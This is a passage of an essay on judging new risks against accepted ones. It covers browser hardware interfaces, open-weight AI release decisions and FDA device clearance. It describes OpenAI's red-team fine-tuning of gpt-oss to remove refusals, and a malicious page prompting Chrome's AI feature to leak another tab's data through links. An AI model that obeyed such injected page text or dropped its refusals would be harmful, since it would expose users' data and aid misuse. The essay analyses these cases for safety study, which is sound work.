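In *Should The Web Expose Hardware Capabilities?*, from January 2021, the web developer Noam Rosenthal examines Russell's argument at length and calls the appeal to the risks of installed programs a fallacy. He writes that if those programs have security problems, the answer should be to fix them, not to relax the security of websites.

Rosenthal mainly objects that Russell compares the abilities of the two kinds of software but leaves out trust and distribution, meaning how software reaches people and what they know about it when it does. Most people can't tell which programming tools built an app, but they know when they are browsing and that a website may come from someone they have no reason to trust. They also know that installing a download can be dangerous, and at work an administrator may forbid it. Rosenthal says he probably wouldn't visit any site if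 he couldn't rely on his browser to keep random sites out of his files.

This also answers Russell's claim that there are only two defensible positions. Apple lets an app use hardware only if the developer is identified and Apple reviews each new version. A website can change its code between visits without telling anybody. App review misses things, but a permission prompt does not provide the same check.

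Rosenthal partly accepts the substitution claim. He agrees that browser makers who refuse a feature should propose a safer way to meet the need, and he doesn't want to send people off to download "a random executable" either. He proposes that a trusted organisation, perhaps the device's manufacturer, should review a small driver for each kind of device. A site would then ask to print a particular model on a 3D printer, rather than to "connect to" the printer for purposes the visitor can't see, and the browser would show a preview. He grants that this would add work for developers and that a reviewed driver could still contain bugs.

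Niels Leenheer, a web developer who favours the hardware interfaces, argues in *Hardware and the web* that a person with a task to do is choosing between a website that can reach one device, with permission, and a native app that "can do whatever it wants", rather than between a browser with these features and one without them. His example is a light bulb he ordered online, which came in a plain box with a piece of paper. A code on the paper led to an app from a maker he knew nothing about. He considers the download link the most dangerous feature a browser has.

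This argument is persuasive for the owner of the light bulb, though "whatever it wants" exaggerates what a phone app can do, since phones make apps ask before they use the camera or location. It is less persuasive for people with no hardware task, such as someone reading a recipe, who can keep reading without clicking "Connect" if the page asks for access to a device. Leenheer's comparison holds only for people who would otherwise install something, but a browser maker also has to decide for people who would otherwise do nothing.

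Leenheer argues that an attacker would need to find a vulnerable kind of device, reach people who own one, and trick them into selecting it, all while suspicious requests drew attention to the site. If a hostile page reached a million people, 1% of them had a vulnerable device plugged in, and 2% of those agreed to connect it, the attacker would get 200 devices. Leenheer thinks he had seen no such attacks because it is much easier to persuade people to download a malicious program.

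### The security keys

WebUSB faced its first serious test in 2018, about a year after Chrome's security reviewers approved it, when researchers found that a web page with WebUSB access could bypass a protection used by some YubiKeys. These are security keys made by Yubico, small devices that prove their owner's identity to a website. Normally, the browser checks which site is making the request, so a fake bank site can't get the response meant for the real one. A page using WebUSB could communicate with the key without that check.

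According to Leenheer, Google remotely disabled WebUSB for everyone, then released an update that restored it but blocklisted Yubico's devices. Rosenthal describes the episode as an exploit that "happened in the wild", whereas Leenheer says researchers reported it and nobody was actively abusing it. Leenheer gives more detail, and by his account the safeguards worked, since Google closed the hole before anyone is known to have been harmed.

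The case is still a problem for the comparison with installed programs. A malicious program on the owner's computer might well have been able to communicate with the key too, so comparing only what malicious programs and websites could do would suggest that WebUSB added no risk. But people buy these keys largely to protect themselves from malicious websites. The key's designers had relied on websites being unable to reach it directly, and WebUSB removed that protection even though websites remained less powerful than installed programs.

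Rosenthal doubts that blocklists will last. They protect against devices already known to be vulnerable, and they grow as more devices appear. A developer could also build a product around WebUSB and then find that browsers had blocked it.

An earlier design would have avoided some of this. Knudsen (2017) recalls that WebUSB originally included a list, stored in the hardware, of the sites allowed to use a device. Google later replaced this with the user's choice of device and a requirement for an encrypted connection. The original design would presumably have kept websites from accessing a security key that had no such list, but it would also have blocked access to millions of existing devices, including most label printers.

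### Reprogramming mice and keyboards

In the 2025 paper *Peripheral Instinct*, Trampert, Hetterich and colleagues ask whether ordinary devices can withstand a hostile website. Manufacturers had always assumed that a device's commands came from a computer its owner trusted. When a browser passes on a website's commands, they still come from that computer, but a stranger may have written them.

The researchers examined 22 keyboards, mice and similar devices from 15 manufacturers to see what such a stranger could do. They ran the manufacturers' configuration software, recorded the USB traffic while they changed settings, and worked out what the messages meant. They then tried to send equivalent messages from a web page through WebHID, and could reprogram 14 of the 22 devices, including models from Logitech and Microsoft.

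Many mice and keyboards let their owners store a series of keystrokes on a button. A hostile page can store its own keystrokes there, and the computer carries them out when the owner later presses the button, because they appear to come from a person typing. The researchers used this to run their own code outside the sandbox without needing a bug in the browser. On some other devices, they could replace the firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, and make a device that was not a keyboard act as one. They also showed that a page could use Web Serial to send text messages from the mobile modem found in some business laptops.

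Closing the tab does not undo these changes, and most of them survive unplugging the device. Mozilla's consent paper had treated closing the window as the web's main form of accountability. Trampert and colleagues point out that even a camera permission normally stops mattering when the user closes the page. But mistakenly giving a site access to a mouse just once can cause harm weeks later, when the user is not browsing.

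The findings undermine the first step in Leenheer's reasoning. He had in mind rare devices with faulty protection against unauthorised firmware, but an advertised feature of common devices turned out to be enough. In the invented example, if 20% of people have a suitable device instead of 1%, the attacker gets 4,000 of them instead of 200. Most people also might not refuse permission. Trampert and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used a browser game to persuade up to 95% of participants to grant web permissions.

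The paper does not refute other parts of his case. The attacks were demonstrations by researchers, not crimes, and each requires the user to grant access to the right device, or an attacker to take over a site that already has access. The 22 devices were not a random sample, so we can't use the 14 vulnerable ones to estimate what share of all mice and keyboards is vulnerable. Most Linux systems block this kind of access by default, and macOS requires the user to give the browser permission first. The manufacturers' configuration programs, which a website could replace, have more access to the computer than a site does.

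The researchers suggest that a device should have to declare that its makers have prepared it for hostile websites, and that browsers should hide any device that doesn't. Their test version required changing one line of Chromium. When they reported their findings, Chromium's developers said they aimed to make the permission prompts clearer, and Logitech said it planned to separate configuration from a device's other functions so that browsers could block it. Chromium's response seems weaker, because a clearer prompt helps people who can judge the danger, and few people would guess that connecting a mouse to a website could let the site type commands later.

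### Mozilla changes course

Mozilla had opposed these interfaces for years. An early security assessment, MozillaWiki's *WebAPI/Security/WebUSB*, rated the threat from USB access "Critical" and listed no use for it on ordinary web pages. In *Intent to Ship* (2018), a discussion of extending WebUSB in Chrome, Mozilla's Boris Zbarsky clarified that the signals from Firefox were "pretty negative". The consent paper of the same year argued that the web does not need every feature that competing platforms have, and that browser makers should not use permission prompts to shift responsibility for safety onto users.

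By 2020 Mozilla had two objections to WebUSB, which Rosenthal quotes from its official position. The first was that many USB devices were not designed to withstand malicious commands and could seriously affect the computers they were attached to. The second was that the resulting risks were too broad to explain well enough for "meaningful informed consent". Neither objection depends on whether installed programs are worse. Firefox users who wanted the features still made that comparison, arguing that anyone who couldn't understand a permission prompt would not understand a downloaded program either. Even if they were right, this shows only that such people are badly protected in both cases.

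In December 2025 Mozilla announced a plan to support Web Serial after all. Stoll (2025) wrote in *Intent to prototype* that serial devices were "not generally hardened against adversarial input", so Firefox would put the feature behind a site permission add-on, as it already did for Web MIDI. In April 2026, Stoll (2026) proposed in *Intent to ship* that the feature be on by default on desktop computers, and it arrived in Firefox 151 on 19 May 2026.

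MDN's *Firefox 151 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026) describe the add-on as "synthetically generated", meaning the browser creates it for the site. The first time a site asks for a serial port, the user has to install this add-on before the usual list of ports appears. Mozilla's *Announcing Web Serial Support in Firefox* says this is meant to help users understand when and why a site wants access, with a fuller explanation than other prompts provide. Each permission covers one site and one port. In organisations that manage Firefox through enterprise policies, Web Serial is off unless an administrator allows it.

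Mozilla's announcement justifies the feature by pointing to what people can do with it, such as programming a circuit board, setting up a home automation device or reading a power meter. It mentions native software only to say that users will no longer need it for these tasks. The argument rests on these benefits and on safeguards, and does not depend on users having already accepted something worse.

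Halfacree gives a different justification in a press article, *Mozilla — Finally — Adds Web Serial Support to Firefox, Starting in Firefox 151*, writing that years of support in Chromium-based browsers had produced none of the attacks Mozilla feared. Chrome has offered Web Serial since version 89, released in 2021, so this record covers about five years and many users, and it deserves more weight than the shuttle's 24 flights. It suggests that attackers have found easier ways to make money. But some attacks may have gone untraced, because a computer treats keystrokes from a reprogrammed device as ordinary typing, and an owner who later found malware would be more likely to blame a download.

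### What the add-on changes

The add-on mainly lowers the share of hostile requests that succeed. If a malicious site asked a million Firefox users for access to a serial port, and 2% had a suitable device attached and would agree to an ordinary prompt, the site would get 20,000 permissions. If three quarters of those people stopped when Firefox asked them to install the add-on, it would get 5,000. These numbers are invented, and without a published trial nobody outside Mozilla can say how many people the extra step stops.

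The extra step has a smaller effect on rate. It comes the first time a site asks for access, so it does not limit how often the site uses a port once it has permission. It also does not help if attackers later break into that site.

The population of users changes more, though the add-on is only partly responsible. Mozilla expects that "Most folks won't use this API", according to its blog as quoted in Slashdot's *Mozilla Brings Web Serial Workflows to Firefox, Collaborates With Adafruit*. Phones don't have the feature, and many office computers will have it switched off, which excludes some of the business laptops whose modems worried Trampert and colleagues. Remaining users with no serial device have nothing to select, whereas nearly everyone at a desk has a mouse or keyboard. This is a good reason to treat Web Serial differently from WebHID, although Mozilla does not give it in its announcement.

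A site still starts the request and can still make it to people who came for something else. Rosenthal had suggested keeping hardware interfaces meant for experiments off until the user turned them on in the browser's settings, so that the user would start the process. Firefox takes this approach only in managed organisations, where the administrator decides.

Some critics complain that people install extensions without caring what they do, so requiring one as a safeguard may teach a bad habit. A stricter critic could add that Mozilla has not answered its own objection from 2020. If nobody can explain the risks of raw access to a device, a longer explanation will not produce informed consent, and the add-on does not mean anyone has reviewed the site's code. Mozilla's best reply is probably that the people who want Web Serial are mostly hobbyists and engineers who know that their boards accept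 new programs, because that is why they bought them. Their consent can be well informed even if most people's would not be, and the add-on may discourage everyone else.

### Where the browser makers stand

| Interface | Google Chrome | Mozilla Firefox | Apple Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebUSB | Yes | No | No |
| Web Serial | Yes, since version 89 | Yes, on desktop since version 151, with an add-on | No |
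| WebHID | Yes | No | No |
| Web MIDI | Yes | Yes, with an add-on | No |

Google presents WebUSB and Web Serial as companions because some operating systems let programs reach a serial device only through its serial port. Mozilla has changed its mind only about Web Serial, and its announcement doesn't mention adding WebUSB or WebHID. Mozilla hopes to turn Web Serial into a formal standard. WebUSB is less likely to become one because it lacks support from more than one camp, which Appelquist (2023), writing for the World Wide Web Consortium's design review group, called a continuing concern.

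Apple has not changed its position. WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, still lists all four interfaces among 16 that it has decided not to implement yet because of "fingerprinting, security, and other concerns", and it does not see a way to resolve those concerns. Fingerprinting means recognising a computer by its combination of settings and equipment. Leenheer gives the example of a browser setting that one user in a hundred switches on. Among a million users, a site that detects the setting can narrow its visitor down to 10,000 people, and with about thirty such clues it may be able to identify a single person.

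Leenheer thinks the risk of fingerprinting is a poor reason to refuse hardware access, and for WebUSB he is largely right. The browser shows the list of devices only to the visitor, so a tracker would have to interrupt people with a conspicuous request and would learn about one device at most. Russell argues, more doubtfully, that no browser can claim to prevent fingerprinting because sites can already identify nearly every user from details such as network addresses and screen sizes. If so, a new clue adds little today. But Apple has been removing such clues, including user-installed fonts, and each new one would make that work less effective. Russell partly accepts this, since he expects any eventual solution to fingerprinting to restrict the new features too.

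Apple's mention of security is brief, but *Peripheral Instinct* gives it much better support than anything in the dispute gives the worry about fingerprinting.

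## When an existing risk does count

Russell and Leenheer had a better argument for WebUSB than the slogan about risks people had already accepted. They argued that someone who can't use a device through the browser will install a program instead. This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a new capability adds to what would exist without it, so it doesn't depend on users having already accepted something riskier.

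An existing risk can make the marginal risk of a new capability small, because an attacker gains nothing he did not already have. The marginal risk can even be negative if the new capability draws people away from something worse. Both claims hold only under certain conditions, which anyone defending the capability has to check.

### Attackers who are already inside

Software companies receive many reports of attacks that work only if the attacker already controls the computer. Microsoft's browser team began its series of posts *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* with these local attacks, which do not qualify for a reward. Raymond Chen, a programmer at Microsoft, labels such reports with a line from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*: "It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway." In the novel, a character locked in an airlock has thought of an escape that would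 work only from the other side of the door.

One of Chen's posts, from October 2023, concerns an attack that requires knowing the domain administrator's password. A domain administrator runs a whole network of Windows computers, so anyone with that password can already do almost anything on any of them and gains very little from the attack. Another post, from 2022, is about replacing the file of a Windows service, a program that runs in the background and often has wide powers. Normally only an administrator can replace the file, and an administrator already has those powers. Chen summarizes that post as "Looking for misconfigured services". If a service is misconfigured so that ordinary users can overwrite its file, they can gain powers they did not have.

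The *Chrome Security FAQ* explains why Chromium excludes from its threat model attackers who can log in as the computer's owner or run software with the owner's privileges. Such an attacker can read the owner's files, email them to himself and alter the browser, and no application can reliably defend against him. Chromium treats infected computers the same way because the attacker's code can do anything the owner can, even if the attacker is far away.

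The reasoning in these cases is that a new path adds little risk if the same attacker could already do the same harm just as easily. In the expression *q*(1 − *p*) for the risk a second attack adds, *p* is 1 because only someone whose first attack has succeeded can attempt the second.

If someone with limited access to a computer can abuse Chrome's updater to gain greater privileges, Chromium may treat that as a security vulnerability, because he can now do more harm than before. The attacker's method also matters. According to Chromium's *Security FAQ*, it isn't a bug if malicious software already running on a computer adds a harmful extension to the browser, but it is a bug if an attacker finds a way to add the extension without direct access to the user's profile.

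For the same reason, the answer for company administrators depends on how much of the computer the company manages. Administrators can already see and change everything on a computer the company fully manages, so a browser setting that allows this gives them no new power. On an employee's own computer, where the company manages only the work profile, administrators need the employee's consent to access anything else, according to Chromium.

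Another of Chromium's exclusions is harder to accept. Chrome's AI features read web pages, and a malicious page may get one of them to produce a link that leaks information when the user clicks it. Chromium does not count this as a vulnerability. It limits where such links can lead and requires a click, and it reasons that web pages can already supply links, so the AI feature "does not add a new attack surface". That is true of the link itself. But a page can put into its own link only what the page knows, and an assistant that can also read another tab might put something from that tab into the link. The same attacker would then be able to do a new harm. (Chromium does accept reports of hidden instructions in a page that make an AI feature leak information or take actions the user did not intend.)

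### Cheaper, wider or longer-lasting paths

Suppose a man has thirty seconds alone with his flatmate's unlocked laptop. In principle he can do whatever she can, including install software that records her passwords, but that takes preparation and some skill, and he has neither. A browser that listed her saved passwords after one click would let him take them all before she came back. Technically it would give him no new power, but it would cut an evening's work to a few seconds. Chromium is right that no browser can guarantee protection against a person in his position, but a measure that a determined spy could get around can still stop many people like him.

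An existing attack path can also be new to most of the attackers who would use it. For the security keys, WebUSB added little for attackers who already had a program on the owner's computer, but a great deal for the far larger number who could only get someone to open a web page. Anyone who defends a capability by saying "attackers can already do this" should therefore specify which attackers they mean.

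Finally, the test fails if the new path outlasts the old one. Malware can already type commands on the computer it has infected, so it gains nothing at first by also storing keystrokes in the owner's mouse. But if the owner later discovers the malware and wipes the disk, the keystrokes remain in the mouse.

The same problem arises when an update fixes the old weakness, as in the earlier example of the stolen secret. A comparison made on release day would leave out the harm that the new feature adds after that update.

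By this test, the website's access to a label printer adds nothing for an attacker who has already persuaded the user to install a program, but critics worry about attackers who have only a web page, and it does help them. The feature's defender therefore has to rely on substitution instead.

### Counting the harm displaced

Substitution is the use of a new capability in place of an older one, which removes some of the older one's risk:

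net change = new harm − harm displaced

In the earlier invented example, installed programs cost their million users $1 million a year, and website prompts cost the 100 million people who see them $4 million. Even if the prompts replaced every installation, they would prevent only $1 million of harm, so the total would still rise by $3 million.

Now suppose the browser could offer the feature only to the million people who would otherwise have installed a program, and that each used it twice a year. With the same share of hostile requests as before, the new harm would be

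1,000,000 × 2 × 0.001 × 0.02 × $100 = $4,000

If the feature replaced half of the installations, it would save $500,000.

| Who gets the feature | Installations replaced | New harm | Harm displaced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | None | $4,000,000 | $0 | +$4,000,000 |
| Everyone | All | $4,000,000 | $1,000,000 | +$3,000,000 |
| People who would have installed a program | Half | $4,000 | $500,000 | −$496,000 |

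The limited feature adds so little risk compared with installations that the defender hardly needs accurate figures. It would offset that risk by replacing 0.4% of installations, or 8,000 of the 2 million a year. If ten times as many of the requests were hostile, it would have to replace 4%.

No browser can tell in advance who would have installed a program, but the limit does not have to be exact. A person who sees 20 prompts a year loses 4 cents on average, so the saving of $496,000 would offset the losses of another 12.4 million people who see the prompts and would never have installed anything. An obstacle that puts off most casual visitors, like the add-on Firefox requires for Web Serial, could be enough.

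The $500,000 estimate is less reliable than the $4,000 one because it assumes that the installations people give up are as dangerous as average. Someone who prints labels from a website is probably giving up the printer manufacturer's own software, while fake download pages will still trick people who want a free game. If the installations people give up were only a tenth as dangerous as average, the saving would be $50,000. The feature would still be worth having, but only because the limit keeps the new harm so low.

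People may also keep the old capability and add the new one. A shopkeeper who installed a label program last year and now prints from a website still has the program on her computer, with whatever flaws it contains. Printing from a website may be so convenient that she does it every day, which increases the new harm without reducing the old one any further. Someone defending the feature could check whether downloads of the manufacturer's software fell after the feature appeared. Without such evidence, the claim that "people will install something worse" is a guess, though often a sensible one.

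### Huber on old risks and new ones

Regulators can also get substitution wrong in the other direction, by refusing a new risk and so preserving a larger old one. Peter Huber argued in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983) that American law did this systematically.

Huber distinguished two ways of regulating. For old risks, such as dust in a cotton mill, an agency usually set standards. It had to show that the risk was significant before it could act, and to consider what the industry could afford. For new risks, such as a food additive, an agency usually screened products before anyone could sell them. The maker had to prove that the product was safe, and the agency could refuse it on the grounds that it didn't know enough about the risk. Huber pointed out that, by the agency's own estimate, the cotton dust standard would still leave 15% of textile workers with a lung disease.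 A stricter standard would have cost the industry too much.

Screening can keep out safe products as well as dangerous ones. If a pesticide needs $20 million of tests and its maker expects to earn $19 million from it, the maker won't submit it, however harmless it is. Huber thought Congress preferred this arrangement because people notice when a law takes away something they use, but not when it keeps a better product from reaching them.

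Huber thought regulators wrongly assumed that new products add to the risks people already face, when most of them "substitute for" old ones. His best example is the soft drink bottle. The Food and Drug Administration banned bottles made of a plastic called acrylonitrile because traces of it, which can cause cancer, leached into the drink. According to him, exploding glass bottles had caused tens of thousands of injuries a year before plastic ones arrived, but the law did not allow the agency to consider which bottle was more dangerous. He proposed putting products that do the same job under a single agency, which would judge them by roughly the same criteria.

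Huber's proposal is a much better argument than the sheer size fallacy. A bottler has to put each drink in some bottle, so glass and plastic are alternatives in one decision, as Hansson requires. The proposal would not let anyone defend plastic bottles by comparing their risk with that of lightning.

The argument depends on his claim that new products are mostly substitutes, for which he gives examples but no count. A person who starts drinking diet cola may give up sugary cola or may drink more cola overall. A substitute can also make things worse, as the hypothetical browser feature did when it was open to everyone.

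Gillette and Krier (1990), in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, give a reason to be suspicious of some new technologies. They agree with Huber that refusing a technology has drawbacks and can leave a more dangerous one in place. But they argue that businesses, left to themselves, do too little about harms that appear late, are spread over many victims, or are unlikely but catastrophic, and they think modern technologies often carry a risk of such harms.

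Delayed harms count for less when a company discounts future losses, which means converting them to their value today. A 1% chance of losing $100 million in 20 years is an expected loss of $1 million. At 10% interest, that loss is worth only about $150,000 now, so a company would reject a $200,000 precaution that eliminated the risk. The manager who makes that decision will probably have left before anyone is hurt. If the harm is also permanent, nobody can learn from the first accident in time to undo it.

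Gillette and Krier were mainly disputing Huber's later proposal that courts should defer to expert agencies, so they do not show that screening is right for bottles. Their argument does suggest when Huber's equal treatment is reasonable. Broken glass causes injuries that people see at once and can count, and most of them heal. A regulator who compares a familiar harm like that with one that would take twenty years to appear has a measurement of the first but only a guess about the second, and so has some reason to ask more of whoever made the guess.

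### AI models that anyone can download

Arguments about marginal risk now play an important part in decisions about releasing AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training. Some developers keep the weights private and offer the model only through their own service, where they can watch for misuse and block accounts. Others publish the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model or train it further, including to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot take back copies that people already have.

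People who defend such releases often say that the dangerous information is on the internet already. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this reply into a procedure, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should take six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
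2. Establish how much risk of this kind exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two kinds of misuse and got opposite answers. The first was finding software flaws automatically. Attackers had used automated tools for this for years, and defenders could use them too. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in doing it with open models. They judged the marginal risk low, on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.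 A finding like this has to be checked again with each generation of models.

The second was making fake sexual images of real people. Here, too, a defender could have pointed to older tools, since people had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on Telegram had produced more than 100,000. But open models made the images much cheaper to produce and let many more people produce them. Users could adapt a model to depict a particular person, and once someone had done that, people with no skill could make the images on a laptop or phone. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable.

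"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviews seven earlier studies of misuse and finds that six did not complete every step of its framework for assessing added risk. It notes that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. A defender who forgets this can use the framework to demand that critics prove their case, and can treat missing evidence of added risk as evidence that there is none, which is a poor rule when a release can't be reversed.

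The paper acknowledges that its framework does not settle whether to release a model. The framework has no method for weighing benefits against added risk, and it does not cover unforeseen dangers. It also allows more than one baseline, the existing level of risk against which an analyst measures the new one. The same model may add a lot to what people can do with a search engine and almost nothing to what they can do with an open model released last month. Whoever chooses the baseline therefore has a good deal of influence over the answer, as does whoever chooses the comparator in the accepted-risk argument.

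### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and it then refused almost none. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

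OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) separates two questions about the results. The first is about absolute risk, namely whether an attacker could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a private model it had judged to be below that level. The altered model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and on that one it was a point ahead. It also did no better than o3 at hacking, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field.

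The second question was about marginal risk, or how much gpt-oss would add to the risk from open models that people could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the harmful training. After that training, gpt-oss generally scored highest, though often by a small margin. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small.

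The study gave harmful training to gpt-oss but not to the other models. An attacker could train those models too, so the study understates what people could already do and overstates what gpt-oss added. The omission would have been a serious flaw if it had instead favoured gpt-oss.

A better criticism concerns one test on which gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models, even before the harmful training. In that test, experts wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, and the model had to work out what had gone wrong when a step failed. Somebody trying to make a weapon has to get through every stage, and might be stuck at exactly this one. If so, a model that is no better than its rivals on most tests could still make the difference. (OpenAI's researchers also found that gpt-oss was worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures,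 which limits how much this matters.)

Test scores also don't measure everything the no-added-power test requires. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be easier to run or retrain than others. Two models with the same score do not give attackers the same power if one needs a rack of expensive processors and the other runs on a single machine.

The comparison with other open models is much stronger than the usual appeal to accepted risks, because those models remain available whatever OpenAI does. Nobody can withdraw them, so there is little danger that the new risk will outlast the old one. However, substitution does little to help the defender here. In the label printer example, the potential victims choose between a program and a website, so a safer option can protect them. In deliberate misuse, the attacker chooses the model and has no reason to choose a safer one.

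### A baseline that rises

Every open model that passes such a comparison becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and serious danger begins at 70. A developer releases a model that scores 43 and says, correctly, that it adds only 3 points to what people can already download. A rival then releases one that scores 46. After ten such releases, the best open model scores 70, even though each release added only 3 points.

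Here the comparator itself rises, unlike in the earlier example of many small capabilities. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, so that a series of releases does not reach a dangerous level of risk through small increases.

The same difficulty affects private models when a developer promises safeguards and a competitor does not use them. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that the company may now adjust its requirements for dangerous capabilities if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.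 Fortune (2025) reported that the change drew criticism.

The clause has some merit. If criminals can get the same help just as easily from a rival's model, refusing to help legitimate biologists does them a disservice and may protect nobody. The condition about overall risk is close to the no-added-power test, and the public announcement would let outsiders dispute OpenAI's reasoning.

But "meaningfully" allows small increases in risk, and these raise the baseline. The Decoder summarised the condition as requiring that overall risk not increase, which would be stricter than what OpenAI wrote. The promise to remain more protective than the rival prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but the least careful developer's safeguards still determine how far OpenAI may lower its own. A rival that runs its model as a private service can also add safeguards later, either by choice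 or because a government requires it. If OpenAI had relaxed its own safeguards by then, attackers could switch to OpenAI's model.

Other parts of the rules use a fixed baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its closest monitoring for dangers that are, among other things, "net new", meaning that existing tools, such as those available in 2021, could not produce the same outcome at that scale, for that kind of attacker or at that cost. An old harm can therefore count as a new danger when it becomes cheaper to cause or reaches more people. The High level in biology likewise depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021. Because the baseline stays at 2021, a competitor's release in 2025 cannot make the next model look less dangerous by this measure.

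OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, contains both kinds of baseline. Its second tier of biological and chemical risk again refers to the tools of 2021. Its lowest tier covers models that give minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines". More becomes publicly available over time, and if open models count as public resources, the lowest tier can grow with every release.

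A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. By 2035, a model might help novices far more than the tools of 2021 did and still add nothing to what everyone has on their phones. Society may also have built better defences, as the fifth of Kapoor and colleagues' steps allows, so that the same score no longer means the same danger. A developer deciding whether to withhold one model needs to know what people can already get, because withholding it may prevent nothing. But the people who decide how much total danger to allow need a fixed baseline, because they can't see the drift by looking at any one decision, as medical device regulators have also found.

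## Official rules that measure new risks against accepted ones

American medical device law contains something close to the accepted-risk argument. A manufacturer can sell most new devices without proving from scratch that they are safe if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds each one "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. This procedure is called 510(k), after a section of the statute. The manufacturer proposes which older device to use for the comparison, and lawyers call that device the predicate.

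A device that passes can serve as the predicate for another, so the baseline moves. American rules on medical research and goals for nuclear power plants also measure new risks against existing ones, but an approval under either leaves the baseline mostly unchanged.

### The test for a new device

FDA's draft guide for manufacturers, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), sets out the legal test. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also either have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source, or have differences that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and be as safe and effective as the predicate.

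This is stricter than asking whether Y is less risky than X. The maker of a hip implant can't point to the dangers of heart surgery, because the two have different uses. The test therefore largely establishes that the new device does as much good as the old one, which is one of the two premises that would repair line 3. The test doesn't cover the other premise, that the alternatives are no better than they were when people accepted the older device. The FDA noticed this gap in 2018 and said it wanted manufacturers to compare new devices with more modern technology.

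The legal requirements for the predicate are looser. It can be a device that was legally on sale before 28 May 1976, when Congress created the present system, one that the FDA has moved out of the highest risk class, or one that passed the 510(k) test itself. Devices already on sale in 1976 did not have to pass this review, so for them line 1 may mean only that patients were exposed. The FDA must refuse a predicate that it took off the market or that a court found to be misbranded or adulterated. But a device can still serve as a predicate after its manufacturer has recalled it, even for a potentially fatal fault.

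### Ten small steps

Suppose that a device causes complications in 5% of patients, and that each new version is 10% riskier than the one before. After ten versions the risk is

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

times the original, so about 13% of patients have complications.

The legal test forbids this, since each version is supposed to be as safe as its predicate. But the difference at any one step is too small to detect without a very large trial. A trial would need about 31,000 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% at the usual level of statistical significance, but only about 200 in each to detect the rise from 5% to 13%. A modest trial of the tenth version against the first would probably reveal the problem, but the manufacturer only has to compare the tenth with the ninth.

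The example assumes that every step adds risk, but most engineers are trying to reduce it. If five steps each added 10% to the risk and five each removed 10%, the final device would be about 5% safer than the original. The procedure allows risk to build up, but some other cause has to keep raising it, such as pressure to cut costs or a fashion for a new material whose faults take years to appear.

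Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, use "predicate creep" for the gradual change that can produce a device quite unlike the one for which scientific evidence exists. They traced the ancestry of a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si, through 50 devices going back to 1981. Those devices fall under 15 of the FDA's product codes, including the codes for operating tables and surgical gauze. Much of the change came from combining features of several older devices in a new one, which allows much larger jumps than 10%. (A device cleared between 2003 and 2018 cited 2.6 predicates on average.)

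Lefkovich and Rothenberg's method detects changes of category, not injuries, so the robot's unusual ancestry does not mean it is dangerous. They accept that laboratory testing usually addresses the risk from small changes, and they worry more about how little of the evidence is public. They describe an earlier study of the ancestry of surgical robots in general, in which only 7.3% of clearances came with clinical data and 27.9% came with no supporting data.

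The records for surgical mesh, which surgeons use to support weak tissue, are no more complete. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examines the 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two were on sale before 1976, so the FDA's website has no information about their safety. Six others have no summary in the FDA's database. The summaries for the remaining three mention laboratory tests but give no details or results, and none of the 11 has public clinical data. The manufacturers may have sent the FDA more than it published, but an outsider checking the start of the chain would find almost nothing. In *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, Pai (2021) similarly complains that a chain of predicates quickly makes it hard to work out why anyone considered a device equivalent.

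### The metal-on-metal hip

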